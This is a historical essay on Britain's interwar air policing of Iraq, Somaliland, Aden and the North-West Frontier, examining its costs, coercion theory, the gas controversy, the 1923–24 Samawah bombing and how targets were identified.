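# Interwar air policing and the promise of cheap coercion at a distance

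## Why Britain chose bombers to police its empire

Air policing is the use of aircraft in peacetime to threaten or bomb a population into obeying a government. Britain practised it between the two world wars in Iraq, Transjordan, Palestine, Aden, Somaliland, the Sudan and the North-West Frontier, the border country between British India and Afghanistan. In some of these places the government also put the Royal Air Force (RAF) in charge of defence and internal order, with soldiers and local troops serving under an airman, a scheme officials called air control. Its defenders said that it cost a fraction of what a garrison did, that hardly any British servicemen died in it, and that it was kinder than sending infantry to burn villages. Since the Cold War, American air force officers have looked to it as a model for occupying a country with few soldiers, according to the military historian Corum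 in *Air Control*. The historian Satia, in *Drones*, treats it as the forerunner of the American drone campaigns over Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan.

Air policing is a form of coercion, which means getting someone to act, or to refrain from acting, by threatening or inflicting harm. Coercion works only if the other side gives in, whereas an army that occupies a town or a policeman who drags a man to a cell takes control physically, whatever the other side decides. Theorists call coercion deterrence when it aims to prevent an act, for example by warning a tribe that bombers will come if it raids a caravan. They call it compellence when it aims to make someone perform an act or stop one, for example by bombing a tribe until it pays its taxes or returns stolen camels.

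Long before it had aeroplanes, the British Empire usually coerced people by sending punitive expeditions. An army column marched to a tribe's main village, burned houses, crops and stores, killed those who resisted, and withdrew. The effect lasted some months or years, and then the army had to go back. Corum thinks there were hundreds, and probably thousands, of such expeditions between 1840 and 1940. As he describes it, air policing replaced the army column with bombing.

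### The price of a garrison

Replacing troops with aircraft became attractive because Britain gained territory after 1918 while its defence budget shrank. The League of Nations gave Britain mandates to govern three former Ottoman territories under the League's authority: Iraq (which the British still called Mesopotamia), Palestine and Transjordan. Britain had 420,000 men in Iraq when the war ended. According to figures quoted in Horne's *The RAF in Command*, British defence spending fell from about £604 million in 1919 to £292 million a year later and £110 million the year after that.

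In August 1919 Winston Churchill, then the minister for both the army and the air force, warned that the government would have to drastically cut the Mesopotamian garrison of 25,000 British and 80,000 Indian troops. Omissi (1990), in *British Air Power and Colonial Control in Iraq*, puts the running cost in early 1920 at about £18 million a year. Walters, an RAF officer, gives £30 million for a garrison of 102,000. The garrison was shrinking, which may explain part of the difference.

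Britain could have withdrawn from most of Iraq. Walters describes a plan to fall back on Basra in the south and keep a single division there to guard the oilfields, at a cost of £8 million a year. But many in government wanted something to show for the lives lost and money spent in the conquest. Omissi adds two strategic reasons for staying: a second route to India, and oil for a navy that was switching from coal.

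### An air force without a job

The government had created the RAF only in April 1918, by merging the flying branches of the army and the navy, and both older services wanted their aircraft back. In December 1919 the RAF's chief, Hugh Trenchard, set out his plans for a permanent peacetime force in a memorandum to Parliament. Churchill's covering note gave the limit for the whole service as about £15 million a year, which was less than the cost of the garrison of Mesopotamia alone.

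Trenchard's memorandum already contains most of the case for air policing. He wrote that recent trouble on India's frontier had shown what aircraft could do, and that it might soon be possible to treat RAF units there "as a substitute for part of" the military garrison. Aircraft could reach the scene of unrest within hours, while an army expedition took time to organise, cost much more and involved "very many more lives".

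On 24 May 1919, during the Afghan war, a single large Handley Page bomber flew to Kabul and dropped 20 bombs, four of which hit the ruler's palace. Half the city's people fled, according to Walters, and Trenchard concluded that air power could serve as "the primary arm" against Afghanistan. But British and Indian troops were also fighting the Afghans, and an RAF summary of the war credited the request for an armistice to cooperation between aircraft and the relief column at Thal.

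### Somaliland, 1920

Trenchard lacked a campaign he could call the air force's own. He got one in British Somaliland, where Mohammed Abdullah Hassan, a religious and tribal leader whom the British called the "Mad Mullah", had fought them on and off since the 1890s. Several army expeditions between 1900 and 1904 had failed to defeat him, and the Colonial Office did not want to pay for another.

The RAF sent eight working aircraft. Gordon, the officer who commanded them, described the theory being tested in his despatch, *The Royal Air Force Post World War 1* (1920). A sudden attack from the air, against which the Dervishes (the Mullah's followers) had no defence, would scatter and demoralise them so badly that troops could finish the campaign by capturing their livestock and destroying their forts. To keep the operation secret, Gordon's advance party said they were prospecting for oil.

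On 21 January 1920, six aircraft set out to bomb the Mullah's encampment at Medishi. Four could not find it through the clouds and instead bombed the fort at Jid Ali and the livestock around it. Engine trouble forced a fifth down on the coast. The sixth found Medishi, and its bombs killed the adviser at the Mullah's side and singed the Mullah's clothes. After those first days, aircraft mainly carried messages between the columns of the Somaliland Camel Corps and the King's African Rifles, scouted, and attacked any groups of men and animals they found. On 4 February, three aircraft bombed the Mullah's last stronghold, Tale. Somali auxiliaries under a British captain then stormed it, and the Camel Corps hunted down most of his personal following. The Mullah escaped to Ethiopia, where he soon died.

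Gordon compared forts to argue that bombing had been decisive. The King's African Rifles took Baran, which no aircraft had attacked, only after a heavy mortar bombardment, and its defenders fought to the last man. The garrisons of Medishi and Jid Ali, which he thought were stronger forts, fled after air raids and even left rifles behind. The contrast is striking, but it is weak evidence because, by Gordon's own account, the troops had also shelled Jid Ali with mortars before it fell. Jid Ali's defenders also fled four days after Baran's garrison had been killed, which may have influenced their decision.

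None of this harmed the campaign's reputation. Corum and Walters put its cost at £80,000, and Horne puts it at £84,000. Corum observes that the RAF, which was fighting for its existence, emphasized the victory and did not dwell on how many of its sorties had supported ground troops.

### Churchill's offer to Trenchard

In mid-February 1920, as the Somaliland aircraft were flying back to the coast, Churchill asked Trenchard whether he would be "prepared to take Mesopotamia on". In return, Churchill offered the air force another five or six million pounds a year and an airman as commander-in-chief. He thought aircraft carrying gas bombs could hold the country with as few as 4,000 British and 10,000 Indian troops in support.

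Horne's comparison of the RAF's £5–6 million with an army estimate of £25 million overstates the saving if Omissi is right that the smaller sum was an increase in the air force's budget, with pay for the 14,000 soldiers still to be added. The outline Trenchard submitted on 12 March gave no total. He promised an estimate, including the cost of the army troops, once his staff had compiled it. He did warn that the scheme would require larger depots in Mesopotamia and bigger RAF establishments at home, though this expansion would have suited a service under threat of abolition.

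The plan went to the Cabinet as a secret print, now among the Air Staff's *Papers relating to transfer of Middle Eastern Affairs to the Colonial Office* (1920). The Air Staff, the senior officers who directed RAF policy from London, proposed about ten squadrons, grouped at a few main stations with Baghdad at the centre. Troops would guard the airfields, and two squadrons of large aircraft would carry soldiers and supplies to distant posts. The planners wrote that aircraft could punish a tribe within hours of a report of trouble, at little risk and expense, and could continue "day after day and week after week" if the first blow failed. The Air Staff said they were convinced that such action "must in time inevitably compel the submission of the most recalcitrant tribes" without any punitive measures on the ground. But they said the force would not be enough to guard the country against foreign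 invasion.

### The revolt of 1920

Iraq rebelled before anyone could try the scheme. Omissi traces the rebellion mainly to British taxation. Corum adds the imposition of an alien, Indian-style administration and the promises of self-government that Britain and France had made in November 1918 and then dropped. The fighting began at Rumaitha on the Euphrates in early July. Rebels ambushed and almost wiped out a column of men mostly from the Manchester Regiment. At their peak they fielded about 131,000 men, perhaps half of them with modern rifles. Many of their leaders had served in the Ottoman army and knew what aeroplanes could and couldn't do.

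Britain had about 60,000 troops and two RAF squadrons in Iraq. It sent 19 more battalions, nearly 30,000 men, mostly Indian, and two more squadrons. The aircraft dropped food and ammunition to besieged posts, scouted, evacuated people and bombed in support of the infantry. One battle that Corum describes shows the limits of bombing alone against determined men. At Rumaitha on 13 October, some 3,000 dug-in rebels held out from eight in the morning until five in the afternoon under artillery fire and constant air attack. They broke only when a full brigade assaulted them. By the end of the year, Britain's forces had 1,040 soldiers killed or missing and 1,228 wounded, and the revolt had cost Britain £40 million. Corum gives an estimate of 8,450 Iraqi dead.

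People drew opposite lessons from the revolt. Lieutenant-General Aylmer Haldane, who commanded in Iraq, praised the airmen but denied that aircraft alone could make a tribe submit once it had committed itself to rebellion. *The Times* declared in August that air control had proved inadequate. Arnold Wilson, the head of the civil administration, thought that the rebels had risen because the shrunken garrison looked weak, which undercut the case for shrinking it further. He also suggested that earlier bombing had caused some of the resentment behind the revolt.

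Churchill and Trenchard presented the air force's work as favourably as they could. Omissi offers a reasonable reply to *The Times* on their behalf, which is that nobody had yet tried air control. On this reading, the revolt was an argument for more aircraft. After the war the air force in Mesopotamia had shrunk to a single squadron, until headquarters transferred a second from Belgium at a time when, as Pirie (1925) recalled in *Some Experiences of No 6 Squadron in the Iraq Insurrection, 1920*, nine men in ten were counting the days to civilian life. The Air Staff had wanted ten squadrons.

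Neither side could prove its case from the events of 1920, because the aircraft had operated alongside an army throughout. But the financial cost was not in dispute, and it was an argument against large garrisons regardless of how effective the bombing had been.

### Whether Britain used gas

Churchill's proposal included gas bombs, and he pressed for faster experimental work on them, especially with mustard gas. History Hit's *Not Our Finest Hour* quotes him as saying that it would punish "recalcitrant natives without inflicting grave injury upon them". Mustard gas blisters the skin, eyes and lungs and can kill, so his claim was false for people without masks or medical care. Many writers have since stated as fact that Britain gassed Iraqis, and opponents of the 2003 invasion often repeated this.

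The historian R. M. Douglas reviewed the evidence in the *Journal of Modern History* in 2009 and found none that British forces ever used gas in Iraq. According to *A question answered* (2009), a summary on the aviation history blog Airminded, Churchill authorised the army to use gas shells there in 1920 without consulting the Cabinet, but the shells arrived too late. In late 1921 he authorised the transfer of gas bombs to the RAF in Iraq, but the Washington disarmament talks then obliged Britain to adopt a policy of not using poison gas first. The only contrary evidence is a 1921 letter in which an Air Ministry official stated that the army had used tear gas against the rebels. Other officials disputed the statement at the time, inquiries in Iraq found nothing to support it, and the ministry withdrew it.

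*Despite claims, U.K. did not gas Iraqis in the 1920s, scholar says* (2009) also quotes Douglas as arguing that using gas would have set off "a public and political storm" that might have ended Churchill's career. This argument rests on likelihood and is weaker than the documentary evidence. *Airminded* makes a better argument from the case of Lionel Charlton, a senior RAF officer in Iraq in 1923–24. He wrecked his career by objecting to the bombing and later wrote books about the danger of gas, but he never hinted that his own service had dropped any. The British intended to use gas and authorised it, but they almost certainly never used it.

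### Cairo and the handover

By March 1921 Churchill was Colonial Secretary and in charge of Iraq. He called the responsible officials to a conference in Cairo, where Trenchard formally proposed that the RAF direct military operations in Iraq and supply the main British force. The conference agreed on a plan for accompanying troop reductions. Air Vice-Marshal John Salmond took command on 1 October 1922. According to Corum, he was the first airman to direct all military operations in a country.

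Salmond had eight squadrons, four companies of RAF armoured cars and about 15,000 levies (locally recruited troops under British officers) and police. He also had a good deal of regular infantry, though accounts differ on how much. Walters counts four battalions and Horne six Indian brigades. Scovill's thesis, *The Royal Air Force, the Middle East, and Disarmament, 1919-1934*, which draws on the command's own reports, counts nine infantry and pioneer battalions in the spring of 1923. This was a much smaller force than the army of 1920, but Britain still used ground troops as well as aircraft to hold the country.

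### Money, survival and ideas about Arabia

Of the possible motives, saving money has the most direct evidence. Churchill worried about the cost of the garrison in 1919, before he had settled on aircraft. His first scheme, that November, relied on mechanised forces on land and river as well as in the air. He wanted to cut spending, and by 1925 British military spending in Iraq had fallen below £3.5 million, according to MERIP's *Omissi, Air Power and Colonial Control* (1992), a review of Omissi's book.

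The RAF's own interests help explain why Britain chose bombers in particular, which money does not. Omissi says Trenchard accepted Churchill's invitation because he wanted an independent peacetime role that would secure the RAF's future, and Scovill's study attributes the RAF's survival partly to its success at cheap security operations. But the RAF did not want a role so badly that it hid the limits of air control. When Churchill's Colonial Office wanted air control in Palestine, the Air Staff objected that it did not suit a "more-or-less civilized country" where the trouble was in the towns, and Trenchard warned that bombing could not clear crowds without indiscriminate casualties.

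The unpopularity of sending troops is harder to isolate as a motive. The press was hostile to the occupation and conscripts wanted to go home, but much of the hostility was about expense. Satia, who emphasizes this motive most, argues that officials used the scheme's low cost politically, to escape the check that taxpayers would otherwise have exercised. She also quotes the Air Ministry's view that "the impersonal drone of an aeroplane" was less obtrusive than soldiers, which mattered in a country that Britain claimed not to be occupying.

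Priya Satia's larger explanation is cultural. *Spies in Arabia* (2008) describes a small circle of British agents, among them T. E. Lawrence and Gertrude Bell, who went to the Middle East before the First World War looking for adventure and spiritual renewal as much as for information. They found the desert unreadable because of its mirages, its shifting sands and witnesses they considered unreliable, and they claimed to know it by intuition. Aircraft appealed to them because a pilot could see past these obstacles from above. Lawrence helped shape the air control scheme but said that it was "not capable of universal application". Alexander, a serving RAF officer, attributes Lawrence's support more practically to his wartime experience of combining aeroplanes and armoured cars with Arab fighters.

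Satia accepts that low cost was critical, but argues that it would have applied equally everywhere, whereas Britain intended surveillance and punishment from the air to be a permanent, everyday method of rule only in Iraq. The premise that cost applied equally looks doubtful. India paid for its own garrison, and Trenchard's memorandum confirms that it would pay for its RAF squadrons on the same basis, so the British Treasury had far less to save there than in Iraq, where it had just lost £40 million. The idea also didn't begin in Arabia, since Kabul and Somaliland came first. Satia quotes the Air Staff's remark that the war had proved the air to have "capabilities of its own" as a lesson of the Middle East, but the sentence in the scheme of March 1920 refers to East Africa as well as Palestine and Mesopotamia.

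Her account better explains why officials felt so sure of a method they had barely tried and why they so easily forgave its errors. Trenchard justified extending it to Waziristan, on the North-West Frontier, by "the psychology, social organization and mode of life of the tribesmen". The Air Staff's phrase about Palestine reflects the same assumption, that such methods were acceptable only outside places they considered civilised. Ministers wanted a substitute for soldiers because of the budget, and Trenchard offered them the bomber to meet needs of his own, but ideas of this kind determined whom they found it acceptable to bomb.

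### Other territories and other empires

The scheme spread quickly from Iraq. Transjordan and Palestine also came under air control in 1922, followed in 1928 by Aden, where the alternative was to send a division of troops at a cost of £6–10 million. A modified version began on the North-West Frontier in 1924, with the army keeping overall command. The RAF also bombed herders in the southern Sudan and nomads in the Somali interior, although it was not in charge in either place. Omissi attributes part of this growth to the Air Ministry's search for prestige and funds while the three services competed for a shrinking budget. Some officials raised the possibility of using air control in Ireland and against strikers in Britain, but the government never adopted it at home.

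Other colonial powers bombed too, generally with less talk of economy or restraint. Italian airmen dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911, and Italy used aircraft heavily when it reconquered the country in the 1920s and early 1930s. France bombed rebels in Morocco and in its mandate of Syria, where its guns and aircraft struck Damascus in October 1925. In all these campaigns the aircraft supported large armies, and neither Italy, France nor Spain built its rule of a territory around its air force as Britain did in Iraq. Churchill had only proposed dropping mustard gas, but Spain dropped it on the people of the Rif, in northern Morocco, in the mid-1920s, and Italy dropped it on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936.

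## How a bombing operation was meant to force submission

When Salmond took command in Iraq in October 1922, he had to make scattered populations obey with a few squadrons and far fewer soldiers than the army had used. He described his method in a letter to Trenchard of 29 September 1923, which Gray quotes at length in *The Myths of Air Control and the Realities of Imperial Policing*. A secret manual, *Air Control Over the Tribes*, gives more detail. The Iraqi Ministry of Defence printed it for its own officers in 1935, three years after independence, but its doctrine was probably British too, since it referred readers to an RAF manual for the choice of targets.

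### From complaint to surrender

An operation usually began with a complaint from a district, such as that raiders had robbed a neighbouring tribe, someone had killed policemen, or a sheikh had ignored an order. The complaint might come from a British civilian adviser or from a Special Service Officer, an RAF intelligence officer who lived among the population and reported on it.

The air commander couldn't start bombing on his own authority. Salmond wrote that he acted only when the civilian adviser on the spot asked him to, and only after the Iraqi interior minister, a British adviser and the High Commissioner (Britain's chief representative in Baghdad) had considered the request. More than once he had advised against an operation because he didn't think it would produce the result the civilians wanted. During the 1920 revolt, a similar instruction required armed aircraft to have written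 orders from a civil authority before they attacked a mob, according to an official file from that year in the Qatar Digital Library.

Officials then settled the terms and summoned the headmen to hear them. The government might want stolen animals back, compensation for a raid, or a cash deposit as a guarantee of good behaviour. If the headmen stayed away or refused, they received an ultimatum. *Tom's book of Air Control*, an online history of the method, describes what came next. The government named a clearly defined area and a date by which everyone had to leave it, and told the men to take out their women and children and sometimes their livestock, household goods and farm tools. After that date aircraft could bomb any house, palm grove or field in the area by day or night, and attack any person or animal seen moving there. The warning mentioned delayed-action bombs, which made it dangerous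 to go home even after the aircraft had left. It also explained how to surrender, for example by giving the place where a political officer would receive the tribe's representatives. Officials sent these messages by leaflet, through agents and neighbouring tribesmen, or by loudspeaker from the air, and gave a final warning at least 24 hours before the first bombs.

Salmond expected continued raids, rather than the first one, to force submission. "The real weight of air action," he wrote, "lies in the daily interruption of normal life", which aircraft could keep up indefinitely. They could knock the roofs off huts in winter and prevent repairs, stop ploughing or harvesting, burn a village's winter stores, and kill livestock, which for a nomadic tribe amounted to a heavy fine.

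The Iraqi ministry explained that aircraft didn't have to attack all the time. They could bomb different targets at irregular hours and sometimes fly over without bombing, so that people never felt safe, although the effect would wear off if the gaps grew too long. The ministry recommended night attacks, including at the wells where people watered their animals, because lack of sleep weakened their resolve. It also advised dropping leaflets warning neighbouring clans that they would be bombed if they sheltered the offenders. This was meant to turn the rest of a tribe against the guilty section. The ministry admitted that tribal law made it almost impossible to refuse a guest, but hoped that bombing would create an exception.

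The ministry stressed the importance of knowing when to stop. Once ordinary life began to break down, commanders were supposed to pause the bombing so that the tribe could show, officially or otherwise, that it had changed its mind. A commander who kept bombing past that point might face a long and difficult campaign.

When the headmen gave in, troops or police flew in with medical staff. According to Gray, they restored order, stopped looting, treated the injured and handed out food. Then they could leave. *British Air Power in Peripheral Conflict, 1919-1976* (Hoffman, 1989) traces this to a policy of "bombing without occupation" that Trenchard devised with Lawrence's help. Since no garrison stayed behind, the government counted on tribes to keep their promises for fear that the aircraft would return.

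Small operations could be much simpler. In Hansard (1924), the official record of Parliament, a minister summarised events in Iraq that spring. In the Afaj district, where three policemen had died on 25 April, the leaders of the offending tribes surrendered after "slight air action". Another chief refused to surrender, and aircraft bombed his headquarters after a warning.

### Exemplary destruction

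The first explanation of why bombing should work was terror. Wing Commander J. A. Chamier set it out in a 1921 military journal article, which Corum quotes at length. Chamier wanted the air force to pick one target, "preferably the most inaccessible village of the most prominent tribe", and attack it day and night with every available aircraft, bombing and machine-gunning houses, inhabitants, crops and cattle. He conceded that this sounded brutal, but he thought it had to be brutal only at the start, because a threat would be enough once people had learned the lesson.

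Chamier's reasoning was about reputation. Destroying a village was meant to influence its neighbours, who would learn what happened to those who refused. The village's own inhabitants had little reason left to comply, since they had already lost most of what they could have saved. The intended effect on neighbours would explain why he chose a prominent tribe, whose punishment everyone would hear about, and a remote village, whose destruction would show that nobody was out of reach.

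In *Ruling the Empire out of the Central Blue*, Hall calls air control "strategic bombing writ small", because it rested on the same belief that bombing could break an enemy's will. He notes that the air power writer J. M. Spaight used the colonial operations as evidence for mass bombing in a war between great powers.

The best-known statement of the early theory is that "within 45 minutes a full-sized village" could be "practically wiped out" and a third of its inhabitants killed or injured. Writers disagree about its source. Corum attributes it to an early version of an official paper, *Notes on the Method of Employment of the Air Arm in Iraq*, and adds that four or five aircraft were enough. The local history page *Letter from Arthur Harris, June 2nd 1924* attributes it to Harris, who commanded a squadron in Iraq and later led Bomber Command against Germany. In that version, Harris wrote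 that Arabs and Kurds "now know" what aircraft could do to a village.

Both attributions are probably right. Harris most likely wrote the sentence and the *Notes* copied it, since the wording is nearly identical, the government published the finished *Notes* in August 1924, and "now know" sounds like an officer reporting on recent raids. If so, a squadron commander's boast became, for a time, part of the RAF's official explanation of its method.

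The army had doubted the theory from the beginning. In a 1920 letter, also in the Qatar Digital Library, the Army Council counted 25 cases of bombing against Arab villages in seven months. It predicted that such frequent punishment would embitter the population and steady the situation only briefly.

### Warning and the inverted blockade

The August 1924 *Notes*, which the Labour air minister presented to Parliament, gave a different explanation. Sluglett (1976) reports in *The Royal Air Force in Iraq* that the government now said leaflets always warned people to take cover, and that the pressure came less from casualties than from damage to morale and "the interruption to the normal life of the tribe". According to Corum, the RAF had to defend itself against charges of inhumanity after Labour took office that year, so later drafts of the *Notes* put more emphasis on warnings and on disrupting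 daily life.

Salmond had made the same argument in a private letter to Trenchard four months before Labour came to power, so the RAF did not invent the theory for Parliament. Harris wrote his sentence after Salmond's letter, so airmen in the same command were evidently explaining their success in two incompatible ways at the same time.

The later method became known as the inverted blockade. An ordinary blockade keeps supplies out of a place, whereas this one used aircraft to keep the inhabitants out of their own houses and fields until they accepted the government's terms. Unlike Chamier's method, it gave the victims themselves a reason to give in, because their losses grew with each day of ploughing or harvest they missed and would stop growing when they submitted. Under this theory, killing them served no purpose, and bombing an empty village worked as well as bombing an occupied one.

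The meaning of "moral effect" changed too. The phrase had suggested that explosions would frighten people so much that they would do anything to avoid more. The Iraqi ministry called this a misunderstanding and used the term to mean the effect of a disrupted life, in which fear combined with weariness, irritation, material loss and a feeling of weakness at being unable to take revenge. It accepted, however, that some loss of life and property might be necessary at first.

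By the 1930s this was the respectable argument for air policing. Charles Portal, who later led the RAF for most of the Second World War, gave a lecture on policing the empire that was published in 1937. Hoffman lists it among the detailed comparisons from the period of air control with army columns.

### How often people were really warned

The inverted blockade depended on warnings, because people couldn't escape or comply unless they knew which area to leave and what the government wanted from them. Harris claimed that villages always had 48 hours' notice, and the Air Ministry also maintained that the RAF always gave warning.

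Corum, drawing on Omissi's research, concludes that this was untrue. Officers in the field often preferred to attack without warning because surprise had more effect. The RAF's headquarters in India accepted the requirement to give warning only reluctantly in 1923, while arguing that heavy casualties produced the greatest moral effect. Its aircraft often bombed tribes on the North-West Frontier without warning during the 1920s. By Omissi's account, French airmen warned villages even less often.

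When officials did give a warning, a single leaflet could precede weeks of unannounced raids, because the Iraqi ministry wanted a tribe to understand that, until it submitted, it might be attacked at any time without further notice. Airmen also had some freedom in applying the terms. One flight commander on the North-West Frontier in the 1930s recalled warning troublesome tribes that any assembly would be bombed, which normally meant ten people. He once found nine, decided that this was "within ten per cent", and blew them up.

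Warnings did not always come before bombing. Most of the evidence of neglected warnings comes from India, where the RAF was not in overall command, and nobody has counted how many operations in Iraq began with a proper warning.

### Nothing to fight and nothing to steal

Trenchard argued, in a passage that Sluglett quotes, that Arabs were "certain to come in" if they had "nothing to fight against on the ground", no rifles to capture and nobody to kill. An army column gave them men to kill and rifles to capture. Hoffman describes how its long supply line attracted raiders looking for weapons and ammunition. The Iraqi ministry added that the prospect of loot drew in neighbouring tribes that had no part in the quarrel, so a small expedition could set off a large war. Aircraft offered nothing to plunder, which made it easier to keep a disturbance local.

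Trenchard put this more colourfully in his first speech to the House of Lords in 1930, recorded in Hansard. Some tribesmen, he said, didn't mind being killed if they had a chance of killing you and taking your boots, but disliked a fight in which they could only lose their own. He compared this to betting, where many people will risk half a crown to win another man's, but hardly anyone will bet sixpence when he can only lose. He also recalled leading an expedition against a tribe that offered to fight if he left his Maxim machine gun behind. He brought the gun, and the tribe submitted without a fight.

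The betting comparison is a good argument for deterrence but a weaker one for compellence. A tribe that expects bombers may decide not to raid, just as a man who sees that he can't win declines the bet and keeps his sixpence. But a tribe already being bombed can't avoid a loss by declining. It has to choose between losing its crops and giving up whatever the government is demanding. Trenchard's premise is also doubtful. He said many tribes loved fighting for its own sake, but Corum points out that British officers tended to overlook political aims such as the Kurds' wish to govern themselves. People with such aims have a reason to hold out even if they can't win any prize by fighting.

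Trenchard said he believed that no bombs had fallen in 90 per cent of the cases in which the RAF had used aircraft over the previous eight years, and in the same speech he asked the air minister for figures. The Labour government had made a similar claim in 1924. According to The Irish News, it said a warning had been enough in five cases out of six. The Hawera Star's *The Air Weapon* (1924) describes the sixth, in which a chief had dammed the Euphrates and threatened a thousand cultivators with starvation. He ignored the warning, so the air force destroyed the dam. This released the water whether or not the chief gave in, so it was not really coercion. Few air operations had a target whose destruction solved the problem directly.

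Field Marshal Plumer, a former High Commissioner in Palestine, answered Trenchard in the Lords. He agreed that an aeroplane circling overhead was an effective threat, but thought it could produce only "passive acquiescence".

### What a threat needs in order to work

Compellence takes more than the power to hurt. The target must be able to do what the government demands, and someone on the other side must have the authority to accept the terms and make others keep them. The people under threat must also believe that the punishment will stop if they comply, or they have no reason to give in. Colonel Raymond Sleeper of the US Air Force came to a similar view when he studied British air control in 1948 as a possible model for dealing with the Soviet Union. Corum reports that the factors Sleeper considered critical included clear objectives, communication with the enemy's leaders and a local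 political structure that could be brought to accept terms.

A case from Aden in 1933, also in Corum, met all these conditions. Yemeni tribesmen had raided a tribe under British protection, driven off its livestock and taken hostages for ransom. The British threatened to bomb the raiders unless they returned the animals, the hostages and the ransom money. The raiders had all of these, and returning them would leave the British nothing to punish. They complied before any bombs fell.

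Official doctrine made the last condition harder to meet. The Iraqi ministry wanted the enemy not to know how far the government would go. That uncertainty helps to frighten people, but it doesn't reassure them that the bombing will end. For raids and armed attacks on the government, the ministry even advised bombing the tribe first and demanding compensation afterwards. It reasoned that people who gave in to a mere threat might not appreciate the consequences of rebellion and might offend again. But a tribe that expects to be bombed whatever it does has little reason to submit early.

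### Samawah, 1923–24

The largest RAF offensive in southern Iraq in the 1920s, which Sluglett reconstructs from official correspondence, met none of these conditions well. In the autumn of 1923 the authorities tried to collect taxes in the Samawah district for the first time in many years. There had been no serious disorder, and British officers could travel freely among the local tribes of the Bani Huchaim confederation.

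John Glubb, then the Special Service Officer at Hillah, found the people "exceptionally poor" and short of water, largely because a powerful sheikh had diverted the channels. He reported that they saw the government as an absentee landlord, interested in them only when it wanted revenue. Glubb suggested talking to the local leaders and dealing with their grievances where possible. Moore, his counterpart at Samawah, toured the area soon afterwards and heard the same complaints in every guest-house.

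The district's British inspector had recommended action over the unpaid taxes, and army and police units moved into position well before anyone proposed summoning the "rebels". Churchill had ruled in 1921 that aircraft must not be used to help collect revenue. The Interior Ministry therefore told the inspector not to make payment the main condition, since any bombing had to be "for defiance of Government orders and not to increase the exchequer". This distinction allowed a minister to assure the Commons in March 1924, as Hansard records, that no raid had ever been carried out for taxation.

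Late in November the government summoned the sheikhs of several sections to Samawah at 48 hours' notice and demanded money as a guarantee of their tribes' good behaviour. Three came, and two of them said they had long ago lost control of their tribes, which Sluglett thinks was probably true. They couldn't provide the guarantees, and the RAF bombed the area. Over two weeks 144 people died and an unspecified number were wounded. Two months earlier Salmond had told Trenchard that casualties from air action were "most remarkably small".

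The government was demanding money from tribes that had very little, and it expected obedience from them that their sheikhs couldn't enforce. Glubb wrote afterwards that a tribesman who saw the government use force naturally concluded that it wanted money, whatever reason officials gave. A tribesman who believed this would have expected submission to bring more tax demands and little relief. Another RAF intelligence officer wrote in April 1924 that the main cause of the trouble was irritation at demands for revenue that the tribes were too poor to meet.

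Some officials may not have wanted the summons to succeed. The air commander's report stated that it had "appeared necessary" that "some definite instance of insubordination should take place" before any punishment. In London, the Deputy Chief of the Air Staff wanted this passage removed before other departments saw the report, because he feared people might think the government had forced a quarrel on a quiet district.

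The BBC's *The 1920s British air bombing campaign in Iraq* quotes a tidier public account of what appears to be the same operation, by Lord Thomson, the Labour air minister. He wrote that the offenders had "refused to come in", that the bombing lasted two days and that many headmen then surrendered. In Sluglett's account, which is more detailed and draws on the officers' own reports, three sheikhs obeyed the summons and the bombing lasted two weeks.

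Even if many headmen did surrender, they had no more money or control over their tribes than before. The government made no other serious attempt to exercise authority over the Bani Huchaim until 1925. That year a squadron helped the police count sheep for the animal tax, and nobody resisted. In 1930 the Special Service Officer at Diwaniyah reported that whole sections of the tribes might have helped their criminal relatives against the police if they hadn't feared bombing. Sluglett concludes that the operation was simply exemplary punishment. By 1930 the RAF was telling Parliament that it relied on warnings and disruption, but people in Samawah remembered something much closer to the lesson Chamier had wanted to teach.

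## How targets were found, hit and counted

Before an air commander could punish an offence, he had to learn who had committed it, where they lived and what the place looked like from above. After the raid, he had to find out what the bombs had done. He depended on different people for each of these facts, and an error by any of them could send bombs to the wrong place or leave deaths out of the record.

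### Officers among the tribes

Officials at the 1921 Cairo conference wanted an intelligence system that would give the earliest possible news of disorder, so that aircraft could act before it spread. In Iraq much of this work fell to the Special Service Officers. Newton's *The RAF's Special Force Before the Special Duties Squadrons* traces their history. They often lived alone in districts that civilian officials considered too dangerous, and few pilots wanted the job. The RAF offered extra marks in the Staff College examination, an advantage in promotion, and allowances for a horse, a groom, a houseboy and an interpreter. It still had to recruit many of the officers from the army, because it could teach a soldier about aircraft faster than it could teach an airman Arabic and tribal politics. H. P. W. Hutson, the only Englishman in Fallujah, took the post partly because the RAF would pay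 him an extra £20 a month for learning the language.

The British started with a map showing roughly where 42 major sheikhs and their tribes lived. Officers added detail by visiting, listening to conversations in people's homes, and noting how families and clans were related.

Late in life, John Glubb described how such visits could produce a target list. His superiors had sent him to tell some settlements between Baghdad and Basra to pay their taxes or face bombing. The sheikhs hosted him warmly for two days and explained that people upstream had taken their water. Glubb then admitted that he had come to map their villages and list targets. They still refused to report to the local official. The next day he led a flight of aircraft over the villages, the people hid, and the RAF bombed the sheikhs' houses and scattered the flocks. The story closely resembles the Samawah operation of 1923,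 which killed 144 people, although nobody dies in Newton's retelling.

Newton treats the episode as a success because Glubb afterwards brought the sheikhs and the interior minister together to settle the dispute over water. The aircraft could single out a sheikh's house because the man leading them had just been the sheikhs' guest.

The RAF had intelligence officers on the North-West Frontier, but most information came from British political officers and paid informers. According to Roe's *Friends in high places*, informers often worked for both sides and were good at misleading the government. An August 1933 newspaper report, *North-West Frontier* (Papers Past), describes officials cross-questioning pilots, agents and runners until they "eventually" located the source of trouble in the Mohmand country.

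Airmen joined aerial photographs into a large montage so that crews could use this information. Grid references identified almost every group of houses. The photographs could show exactly where a house stood, but informers had to supply the names of the people who lived there. An informer's mistake, or his grudge against a neighbour, could therefore make the wrong house a target, even when the grid reference was accurate.

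### Finding the right village

Crews could get lost even with a good map. Roe writes that navigation on the Frontier was difficult, that villages were hard to tell apart from 7,000 feet, and that the RAF bombed a number of them by mistake. Leaflets also sometimes went to the wrong villages or arrived too late. During the fighting of 1919–20, Major Parsons, the political agent for South Waziristan, flew with the bombers to guide them and point out targets, and received the Distinguished Service Order for it. More often, officers of the Scouts, a locally recruited force, flew as observers.

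Satia found that it wasn't unusual for aircraft in Iraq to bomb the wrong town, even though the flat, bare terrain was supposed to make targets easier to find. She also found that people hid in watercourses and behind hillocks, and she quotes a report of "quite inexplicable failures" to notice whole sections of Bedouin tribes on the move.

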